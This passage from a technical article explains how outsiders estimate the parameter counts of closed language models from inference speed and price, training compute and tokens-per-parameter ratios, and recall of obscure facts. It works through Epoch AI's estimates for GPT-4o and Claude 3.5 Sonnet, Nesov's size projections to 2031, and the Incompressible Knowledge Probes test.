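Here $W$ is the combined bandwidth of the chips in bytes per second, $p$ is the number of bytes per parameter, and $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters.

For example, a dense model with 200 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 200 gigabytes. It could run on eight H100s, a common data-centre chip. NVIDIA lists the bandwidth of the SXM version at 3.35 terabytes per second, or 26.8 for all eight. At that rate, the chips can read the whole model 134 times per second, which means at most 134 tokens per second. Real systems fall short of the listed bandwidth. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, Epoch AI, 2025) assumes they sustain 75% of it, which lowers the maximum to about 100 tokens per second.

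Arithmetic takes much less time than reading the parameters. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 400 billion operations for this model. Eight H100s can do about 16 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic takes 0.025 milliseconds. Reading the parameters takes 7.5 milliseconds, 300 times as long.

Someone who knows the chips can also use the bound in reverse. If a dense 8-bit model writes 134 tokens per second on eight H100s, it has at most 200 billion parameters. The size of a slow model is harder to estimate, because a small model can also run slowly.

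### Sharing the chips between users

Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, since the chips would otherwise spend most of their time waiting for memory. Each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every user. At $2 an hour per H100, the rate Erdil assumes, eight chips cost $16 an hour. One user at 134 tokens per second would receive about 480,000 tokens an hour, at $33 per million. If 100 users could share the chips at the same speed, the cost would fall to 33 cents per million.

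In practice, serving several users at once slows each of them down, because the chips also have to read a separate store of intermediate results for each conversation, called a key-value cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the effect for Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. With conversations of about 8,000 tokens, a single user could get up to 200 tokens per second, but eight users would get at most 82 each.

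Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), a lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope, covers the same trade-off. Some coding services sell it as a "fast mode", which according to the podcast generates text 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Pope attributes this mainly to batch size. A size estimate based on the fast mode's speed would be too low, and one based on its price would be too high.

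### Why speed falls with the square root of size

According to the simple bound, doubling the number of chips doubles the speed. But chips that share a model have to exchange results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as more chips take part. Erdil's model of inference (running a trained model) adds the delays. In a simplified version for dense models, the time per token on $G$ chips is

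$$T(G)=2c\,(\sqrt{G}-1)+\frac{pN}{G\,w}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $w$ is the bandwidth of one chip, and $c$ is the delay for one hop between chips, added up over all the exchanges in all the layers. The first term is communication, which grows with the number of chips. The second is reading the parameters, which shrinks. The best compromise for Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, is about 26 H100s. For the 540-billion-parameter PaLM it is about 79. Adding more chips would make either model slower.

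For large models at the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly

$$T_{\min}\approx 3\,c^{2/3}\left(\frac{pN}{w}\right)^{1/3}$$

The second factor in this time grows with the cube root of $N$. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which raises $c$. If the number of layers grows as $N^{1/4}$, then $c^{2/3}$ grows as $N^{1/6}$. Adding the exponents gives 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, so the time per token grows with the square root of size, and speed falls with the inverse square root.

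Suppose one dense model generates text three times as fast as another. If both run on the same fixed set of chips, the memory-bandwidth bound implies that the faster model is a third of the size. If each runs on its own best number of chips, the square-root rule implies that it is a ninth of the size. Because the square-root rule squares the speed ratio, overestimating that ratio by 25% leads to a 56% error in the size ratio.

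The rule can be checked against models of known size. The best times for three versions of PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the smallest version, the rule gives 85 and 512 billion for the other two, which is 36% too high and 5% too low. In 2024 the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150. From those speeds, the rule gives 57 billion for the larger model, 19% below its true size.

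These results are better than such a simplified model would normally give. Erdil notes that several effects it leaves out seem to cancel out. The checks also compare models that run on similar hardware and whose providers are trying to run them fast. An outsider often can't confirm these conditions for a closed model. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the paper, recommends the rule only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

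### The 2024 estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Six months before that paper, Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, had used an internal Epoch AI model to estimate the sizes of two leading closed models. The starting point was what customers could observe at the time:

| Model | Tokens per second for one user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
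| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 |

The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o was much cheaper than both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and about two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Its price and speed suggested that it was a much smaller model.

To estimate how much smaller GPT-4o was than GPT-4, Erdil started with GPT-4's leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters. He calculated how fast GPT-4 could run at different costs on H200 chips, a successor to the H100, assuming a price of $3 per chip-hour, and then repeated the calculation for scaled-down versions. GPT-4o had to be much smaller than GPT-4 to run comfortably above 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's price. The exact ratio depended on OpenAI's profit margin, but about an eighth seemed likely. That would be 225 billion parameters,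 which Erdil gave as around 200 billion. He warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two, so the range is about 100 to 400 billion.

The square-root rule alone, applied to the speeds in the table, gives a somewhat higher range of 240 to 540 billion parameters for GPT-4o. This assumes that GPT-4 Turbo was as large as GPT-4. But Turbo was cheaper and may have been smaller, in which case these figures are too high.

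Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o. With a highly optimised set-up, its price might just have covered the cost of running the original GPT-4 at 60 tokens per second. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, so Sonnet had to be significantly smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also slowed down little with prompts of 100,000 tokens. He guessed that it had about 400 billion parameters.

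These estimates are for models that have since been replaced, and they are a poor guide to the sizes of the successors. Erdil expected the shrinkage to end, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Grok 3, released two months later, has more parameters than GPT-4 if Musk's figure of 3 trillion is right.

### Changes in speed without a change in size

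Developers can make a model faster without changing its parameter count, for example by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Under the simple bound, going from 8 bits to 4 would double the speed, but communication delays take up part of each token's time and limit the gain. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, the speed rises from 99 to 122 tokens per second, or 23%.

Speculative decoding has a larger effect. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first rejection. The large model can produce several tokens each time it reads its parameters, without loss of quality. Llama 3.1 405B runs about twice as fast at the same cost per token if it accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%.

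Speed also depends on the provider. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied open-weight models that several companies offered online in late 2025. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among providers raised average speed by about 90% compared with using DeepSeek's own service.

An outsider who doesn't know about these differences will misjudge the model's size. The last column shows the error under the square-root rule:

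| Difference | Effect on speed | Apparent change in size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit parameters | 23% faster | 34% smaller | Erdil |
| One generation newer NVIDIA chips | About 25% faster | 36% smaller | Erdil |
| Choosing among providers | About 90% faster | 72% smaller | Li and colleagues |
| Speculative decoding for a 405-billion-parameter model | Twice as fast | 75% smaller | Erdil |
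| Fast mode | 2.5 times as fast | 84% smaller | Dwarkesh Podcast |

If the effects multiply, a model with 4-bit parameters, newer chips and speculative decoding runs about three times as fast and looks roughly a ninth of its real size. Comparing two models from the same company at the same time removes some of this error, since the chips and software are more likely to be similar.

The estimate of a 25% gain per chip generation comes from NVIDIA's older V100, A100 and H100 chips. It assumes a fixed cost per token, and other hardware can make a much bigger difference. NVIDIA's newer GB300 racks link 72 chips with a combined bandwidth of about 576 terabytes per second. If communication delays are ignored, such a rack could run a dense 8-bit model of 4.3 trillion parameters at 134 tokens per second, which is the maximum speed for a 200-billion-parameter model on eight H100s.

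Cerebras, which makes chips the size of an entire silicon wafer, is an even more extreme case. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains how the company runs multi-trillion-parameter models at 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second. Its worked example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, which Cerebras spreads over 59 wafers to keep them in fast on-chip memory. Applying the square-root rule to a speed of 1,000 tokens per second, with Llama 3 8B on NVIDIA chips as the reference, gives an estimate of 1.3 billion parameters, which is more than 2,000 times too low.

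### What a price includes

Price includes a profit margin that outsiders rarely know, so using it to get around the problem of unknown speed settings introduces another source of error. If two models are both priced at $10 per million tokens, but one developer keeps half of that as profit and the other keeps 80%, the models cost $5 and $2 per million tokens to run, a 2.5-fold difference.

A price cut is just as ambiguous about model size. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at $25 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). The previous Opus had cost $75. The new model may have been smaller, but cheaper chips, better software or a lower margin could also explain the cut.

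Competition between providers of the same open-weight model should push prices towards cost. Erdil found that the fastest provider of the two smaller Llama 3 models charged less than about twice the cost of renting the chips. But according to Li and colleagues, the listed prices of many models cluster near the developer's official price. Providers may have copied that price, so similar prices are weak evidence about cost. The same study found that neither total nor active parameter count fully determined the price in a selection of large models.

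Prompt length complicates prices further, because the key-value cache grows with every token. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that each user's cache reaches 36 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, while the model's parameters take up 244 gigabytes. With more than about seven such users, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters. OpenAI charges extra for GPT-5.6 prompts above 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic's price per token stays the same at any length. In Epoch AI's 2026 timing tests, prompt length also affected the delay before the first token differently for the two companies' models. Such differences can come from the design of the attention mechanism, so size estimates should rely on short prompts.

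### Active and total parameters

The memory-bandwidth bound uses active parameters because the chips need no others to write one user's token. In a mixture-of-experts model, though, the tokens in a batch go to different experts, and the chips end up reading most of the model. In DeepSeek's V4 Pro, each token uses one in 64 of a layer's routed experts. If the routing were random, a batch of $b$ tokens would use this share of them:

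$$1-\left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^b$$

That is 1.6% for one token, 63% for 64 and 98% for 256. With a large batch, reading time therefore depends on total parameters, as Pope's equations also show, while arithmetic still depends on active parameters.

Even so, a provider with enough customers can largely hide its model's total parameter count. If a developer doubles the number of experts without changing how many each token uses, and also doubles the number of chips and users, each chip reads about as many bytes and does about as much arithmetic as before, and the cost per user is the same. Speed and cost per token therefore barely change, although total parameters have nearly doubled. The main difference is some extra communication between chips, which Erdil expects to be small as long as there are at least as many experts as chips.

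Extra active parameters are harder to hide because each one adds a multiplication and an addition for every token, by Epoch AI's count, and sharing the chips with more users doesn't reduce that work. The effect is clearest in the cost of reading a prompt. The chips process all the prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck and the cost depends mostly on active parameters.

Erdil's calculations for efficient set-ups on H100s show how little speed reveals about the total:

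| Model | Total parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (dense) | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 671 billion | 116 | $1.10 | 54 |
| GPT-4 (mixture of experts, leaked design) | 1.8 trillion | 61 | $4.53 | 100 |

DeepSeek-V3 is slightly faster than Llama 3 70B despite having almost ten times as many parameters, and GPT-4 matches the speed of a dense model less than a quarter of its size. The GPT-4 figures assume 16-bit parameters and the others 8-bit. Running cost reflects total parameter count somewhat better than speed does. DeepSeek-V3 costs four times as much to run as Llama 3 70B, partly because spreading it over 54 chips adds communication between them. But developers don't publish their costs, and the unknown profit margin in their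 prices could hide a fourfold difference.

An estimate of active parameters must be multiplied by the model's ratio of total to active parameters before it can be added to a cumulative total. That ratio is 1 for a dense model and about 33 for V4 Pro, so a model with 50 billion active parameters could add anything from 50 billion to more than 1.6 trillion.

Erdil's figure for GPT-4o also depends on this ratio, because he scaled down GPT-4 and kept the leaked design's ratio of total to active parameters. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters for each token, it could have had well over 400 billion in total at the same speed and price. The factor of two is therefore too narrow a range for total parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimates size from factual recall, describes the uncertainty of Epoch AI's method as "2×+".

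### Tests against true sizes

Nobody can check the 2024 estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly, because neither model has an official parameter count. The closest substitute is a blind test on open-weight models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated sizes partly from response times and was off by about 50 to 65% on average for models above 3 billion parameters. The largest model in that test had 30 billion parameters, less than a sixth of Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o. The researchers had not tested the timing method on mixture-of-experts services or across different serving set-ups.

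## Estimating size from training compute and data

A model's size can also be estimated from its training, regardless of how the company serves it. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computation a training run took, for instance from satellite images of the data centre, and a short formula converts that into a parameter count.

### From compute to active parameters

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. For a model with $N$ active parameters that processes $D$ tokens, training compute is therefore

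$$C\approx 6ND$$

$C$ is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, and $D$ counts repeated text each time it is used. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP. The formula also holds for mixture-of-experts models if $N$ includes only the active parameters, as *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) notes.

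Someone who knows only $C$ has one equation with two unknowns. The usual way out is to assume a number of tokens per active parameter, $r$. Substituting $D=rN$ gives

$$N\approx\sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}}$$

A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would then produce a model with about 0.9 trillion active parameters at $r=20$, or 0.4 trillion at $r=100$. The square root reduces the effect of errors, so if the compute figure is four times too high, the estimated size is only two times too high.

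### Tokens per parameter

The value of 20 comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, which trained a model called Chinchilla to test it. In the form that Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) give in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, the Chinchilla law is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. $E$ is the part that no model can avoid, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more text. With compute fixed, a bigger model gets fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest where

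$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If the two exponents are about equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is about the same for every compute budget. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. According to Thompson, an earlier scaling law from 2020 had led developers to use only about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Most developers now train on far more than the Chinchilla law's 20 tokens per parameter. The law gives the best model for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running it afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text can be nearly as good and much cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in open-weight language models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025, when recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla value.

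The table uses figures from Epoch AI, except for V4 Pro, where it combines DeepSeek's parameter counts with the 33 trillion training tokens that Thompson lists:

| Model | Released | Tokens per active parameter | Total parameters per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 20 | 1 |
| DBRX (Databricks) | March 2024 | 333 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 214 | 1 |
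| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 39 | 1 |
| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | November 2024 | 135 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 400 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 484 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 673 | 33 |

Assuming $r=20$ for a recent model can greatly overestimate its size. DeepSeek-V3 took about $3.4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so $r=20$ would give it 168 billion active parameters, but it has 37 billion. Knowing the developer isn't enough to determine $r$ either, since $r$ differs more than fivefold between Meta's two Llama models, which came out three months apart.

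The ratio of tokens to parameters can be far higher for small models. Thompson lists one with 350 million parameters and 80,000 training tokens per parameter. Ardalani et al. (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that the best ratio varied by orders of magnitude with the methods used to improve the quality of the training text.

### From active to total parameters

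If a model has $k$ total parameters for each active one, the estimate of its total size is

$$N_{\text{total}}\approx k\sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}}$$

At $10^{26}$ FLOP and $r=100$, a ratio of total to active parameters of 8 gives about 3 trillion total parameters. A ratio of 32, close to that of recent open-weight models, gives about 13 trillion. The same fourfold increase would otherwise require 16 times as much compute. For a well-documented training run, the assumption about sparsity (the share of parameters that a token does not use) therefore matters more than the compute figure.

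Training compute alone does not determine the ratio of total to active parameters. In Apple's experiments, sparser models reached a lower loss for the same training compute, and as sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones. Amazon researchers Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. Under that law, at $3.3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, loss kept falling up to the sparsest design in their range, which had about 67 total parameters per active one.

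Hardware limited how sparse the models could be. Very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so designs sparser than about 25 to 1 could not complete the computation required by the scaling law in five days on 32 NVIDIA B200 chips. A developer with different chips would have a different limit, so an outsider estimating a model's size needs to know about the hardware as well as the compute.

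Choosing $r$ and $k$ separately is also risky, because the two tend to rise together. The three models in the table with the highest $k$ all have at least 400 tokens per active parameter. Combining $k=32$ with $r=100$, as in the 13-trillion estimate, resembles none of them. Scaling up V4 Pro in its own proportions gives a much smaller model for the same $10^{26}$ FLOP:

| Assumed proportions | $r$ | $k$ | Active parameters | Total parameters |
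|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, as in Chinchilla | 20 | 1 | 0.9 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| Moderately sparse | 100 | 8 | 0.4 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Very sparse, with the same $r$ | 100 | 32 | 0.4 trillion | 13 trillion |
| As in V4 Pro | 673 | 33 | 0.16 trillion | 5 trillion |

### When text runs short

These calculations assume that the developer has enough text. A developer with too little can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes added less and less.

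Lovelace and colleagues, at Cornell, trained hundreds of small models to find out what to do beyond that point. Repetition causes overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training text instead of general patterns, and each extra pass did more damage than the one before. With enough compute, a larger model and fewer passes worked better. In one test with 500 million tokens and $2\times10^{19}$ FLOP, the Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes, while the Cornell law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The larger model predicted text better. The Chinchilla law could therefore underestimate the size of a model whose developer was short of text.

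A law that the research group Q Labs published in November 2026 goes much further. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, add a benefit from ensembles, groups of models that make a joint prediction by averaging:

$$L=L_{\text{Chinchilla}}+L_{\text{overfitting}}-G\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{\mu}$$

The first term is the Chinchilla law, with repeated tokens counted on every pass. The second is the overfitting penalty from Cornell, which is zero for a single pass. The last is the gain from an ensemble of $M$ models, which is zero for a single model and approaches the ceiling $G$ as the ensemble grows. The ceiling depends on model size, the amount of unique text and the number of passes. For larger models and more passes, the researchers also strengthen weight decay, which limits overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero.

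For 5 trillion unique tokens, the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 250 billion parameters, whatever the compute budget. At $10^{29}$ FLOP, the Q Labs law gives about 7,000 times as many, or 1.75 quadrillion across the whole ensemble.

That number is hard to compare with an ordinary parameter count. One pass of 5 trillion tokens through 1.75 quadrillion parameters takes about $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, so the budget covers only two passes, but each model is meant to train for several. This is probably because the ensemble includes snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in one training run. Counting them all would inflate a cumulative total, as counting derivatives would.

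Applying the law to 5 trillion tokens is also a long extrapolation. The researchers found that their training settings stayed close to optimal at 16 times the compute they had fitted, but one of the fits they show used only 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion. An earlier paper, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), also found gains from larger models, stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting) and ensembles, using 200 million tokens. These results are relevant to what developers might build once text is scarce, but they don't justify raising the estimates for existing models a thousandfold.

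### Where the compute figure comes from

Developers who don't disclose a model's size usually don't disclose its training compute either. If the hardware is known, Epoch AI estimates the compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed that real runs achieve, typically 30 to 50%.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the low figures give $1.2\times10^{26}$ FLOP and the high ones $5.7\times10^{26}$. This nearly fivefold range in compute becomes a twofold range in active parameters.

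A new model may take less compute to train than the one before it. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training.

When the hardware is unknown as well, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its staff plot the scores of models with known compute against that compute. They fit an S-shaped curve to each plot, then read off the compute that matches the score of the model they are estimating. To check the method, they leave out some scores and see whether the estimates remain reasonable. They may also restrict the comparison to models that use compute with similar efficiency. For leading models of 2024, that meant models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

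Benchmark scores give only a rough estimate of training compute. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Some newer models score above this trend, and a model 6 points above it would seem to have used about three times as much compute as it did.

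Better training methods can cause much larger errors. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. Assuming that Magic's model used as much compute as V4 Pro's would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 50 and its active parameters by a factor of about 7.

A size that rests on benchmark scores carries this error as well as the errors in $r$ and $k$. Suppose the compute is right to within a factor of 10, $r$ to within a factor of 5 and $k$ to within a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they combine as

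$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac12\log_{10}10\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12\log_{10}5\right)^2+\left(\log_{10}2\right)^2}\approx0.68$$

which is a factor of 4.8 in either direction. An estimate of 6.5 trillion parameters would then mean anything from 1.4 to 31 trillion. With compute this uncertain, it adds more error than the sparsity ratio does.

Some compute figures are also based on a guess about model size. For GLM-4, Epoch AI multiplied the stated 10 trillion training tokens by a speculative 200 billion parameters and by 6 to get $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Anyone who estimates the model's size from that figure and the same token count will get the 200 billion back and may mistake it for confirmation.

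### Nesov's projection to 2031

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, combined the formula with the memory of upcoming chips to project the size of the largest models. He assumes a model must be able to generate up to 80 tokens per second, with speculative decoding tripling its speed. That leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass through the model. He also assumes parameters take 4 bits each and fill half the memory, leaving the rest for key-value caches.

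A large model can be spread over several racks of chips that work one after another, but each rack adds time. If a rack takes $t$ milliseconds to read all its memory, a pass through $n$ racks takes about $(n+1)t/2$ milliseconds. For NVIDIA's GB200 racks, $t$ is 24, which allows two racks. Half of their combined memory of about 28 terabytes holds roughly 27 trillion parameters.

Nesov then estimates pretraining compute from the power supply and chips that a leading AI company is likely to have, assuming three months of training at 40% of peak speed. For 2026 this means 200,000 H100s or the equivalent. He uses $r=120$ with $k=8$ and $r=240$ with $k=30$, based on Meta's results for dense models and Apple's for sparse ones.

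Finally, Nesov assumes that developers have 200 trillion unique tokens, which stop being enough in 2027. If the best model would need four times as many unique tokens as developers have, he doubles its active parameters and trains it on the data twice. He bases this rule loosely on the Cornell experiments, which used about a ten-billionth of the compute he expects for 2031.

| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | $k$ | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory limit |
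|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.3\times10^{27}$ | 8 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | $6\times10^{27}$ | 8 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | $2\times10^{28}$ | 30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | $8\times10^{28}$ | 30 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | $1\times10^{29}$ | 30 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
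| 2031 | $2.2\times10^{29}$ | 30 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | At least 2,900 trillion |

Every projected model is well below its memory limit. Memory matters mainly because it determines when developers can use a ratio of 30, which Nesov expects in 2028. The change in ratio accounts for most of that year's eightfold increase. With $k=8$ and $r=120$, the 2028 estimate would be about 75 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion.

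The supply of text matters almost as much, and more text means smaller models. Without a shortage of text, the 2031 model would have about 370 trillion parameters, roughly a quarter of the projected size. An older Epoch AI forecast put the supply by 2030 at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including repeated passes. Nesov's 2031 model would process about 780 trillion tokens, near the bottom of that range.

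The early steps are hard to check. Nesov's method gives 7.2 trillion parameters for 2025, while Musk says Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion. GPT-4.5 may have come closer to Nesov's figure. OpenAI has not disclosed its size, but combining Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5's hardware with Nesov's proportions gives 3 to 7 trillion.

For 2026, only rumours and estimates match the projected 10 trillion parameters. In August, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, gave 3.5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. It also reported an estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5 and a rumour of 10 trillion for the then unreleased GPT-6. The article attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so its figures for closed models deserve little weight. The smaller Chinese models don't refute the projection, because Nesov expects developers with less compute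 and smaller server systems to build smaller models.

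## Estimating size from what a model knows

A model's speed and training compute mostly indicate its active parameters, so estimating the total from them requires a guess about sparsity. Testing the model on obscure facts may avoid that guess. A model has to store such facts in its parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token, so how many it can recall is evidence about its total parameter count.

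### Bits per parameter

A model that has learned to add can add numbers it has never seen, but it can't deduce the year a small museum opened. If that year could be anything from 1500 to 2025, recording it takes about 9 bits, because there are about 500 possibilities and $2^9=512$.

Parameters can hold only a limited amount of such information. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter in experiments with made-up facts, and Morris and colleagues later put it at about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. The usual range is therefore 2 to 4 bits. If a model stores $F$ facts of $b$ bits each and can hold $c$ bits per parameter, its size $N$ must satisfy

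$$N\ge\frac{Fb}{c}$$

Storing a billion founding years would require at least 4.5 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 2.5 billion at 3.6 bits. Recall gives only a minimum size, because a large model may recall few facts if its developer used too little training text or trained it to refuse to answer when unsure.

Nobody can count everything a model knows, so researchers test a sample. The sampled answers alone provide almost no evidence of size, since 1,400 answers of 9 bits each would fit into about 6,300 parameters. Researchers infer size from the untested facts that the model has probably also learned. For example, a model that can correctly say when an obscure museum opened has probably learned millions of equally obscure facts from the same web text. If its developer had trained it on the test questions, this method would greatly overestimate its size. To convert a score into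 a size, researchers need models of known size for comparison.

### A test of 1,400 facts

Bojie Li published the first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* in April 2026. The test has seven tiers of 200 questions, from common knowledge to facts that hardly any web page mentions. Li sorted the questions with the help of six reference models:

| Tier | Example | Reference model that can answer |
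|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) |
| 2 | The composer of the Enigma Variations | Qwen 2.5 7B (7.6 billion) |
| 3 | The founding year of Hunan Normal University | Qwen 3 32B (32 billion) |
| 4 | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | Qwen 3 235B (235 billion) |
| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) |
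| 6 | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) |
| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill is located | None |

A question belongs in tier 4, for instance, if Qwen 3 235B answers it correctly and Qwen 3 32B doesn't. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which often means the question is ambiguous. Sorting questions this way inflates each reference model's score in its own tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 94% in tier 6 for that reason, and Li advises against using the test to estimate its size.

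GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its suggestions fell in the two easiest tiers regardless of the difficulty Li requested, since a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. For the harder tiers, Li drew 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote 345 about computer scientists. The questions about computer scientists ask for a scientist's field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author, so that guessing a popular field doesn't earn full marks. The remaining 97 questions were mostly written by hand. Gemini 3 Flash, another AI model, graded the answers.

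### From a score to a size

In each of the test's seven tiers, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, staying low until models are large enough, then rising and levelling off near 100%. The curves for harder tiers rise at larger sizes, and the average accuracy across all seven rises by a roughly constant amount each time a model's size grows tenfold.

Li later revised the paper, and the revision fits this line to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

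$$A=0.242+0.159\,\log_{10}N$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers, and $N$ is the total parameter count in billions. Solving for $N$ gives an estimate for a model of unknown size:

$$N=10^{(A-0.242)/0.159}$$

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an exponent of 3.67 and an estimate of about 4,700 billion (4.7 trillion) parameters. A change of one percentage point in the score changes the estimate by about 16%, and an increase of five points doubles it.

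To measure the error, Li left out one open-weight model at a time, fitted the line to the others and used it to predict the missing model's size. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, with 72% of predictions within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

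Even that range is probably too narrow. The largest model used to fit the line is DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the only others near that size are versions of Kimi K2, with about 1 trillion. An estimate of 4.7 trillion assumes that the line continues well beyond these sizes, where Li acknowledges that the uncertainty is greater.

Li's results cover 100 open-weight models of known size, and for seven of these the predicted size is at least seven times too small. The calibration also excludes some of the worst failures, because Li left out seven models that refuse too often or that later training has damaged. For example, Hermes 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, scored like a model with 22 billion parameters. An outsider has no sure way to tell whether a closed model has the same problem.

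Estimates can vary widely even for a single set of parameters. V4 Pro's score implies 2.2 trillion parameters with extended reasoning on, but 181 billion, about a ninth of its true size, with reasoning off.

### The replication and the revision

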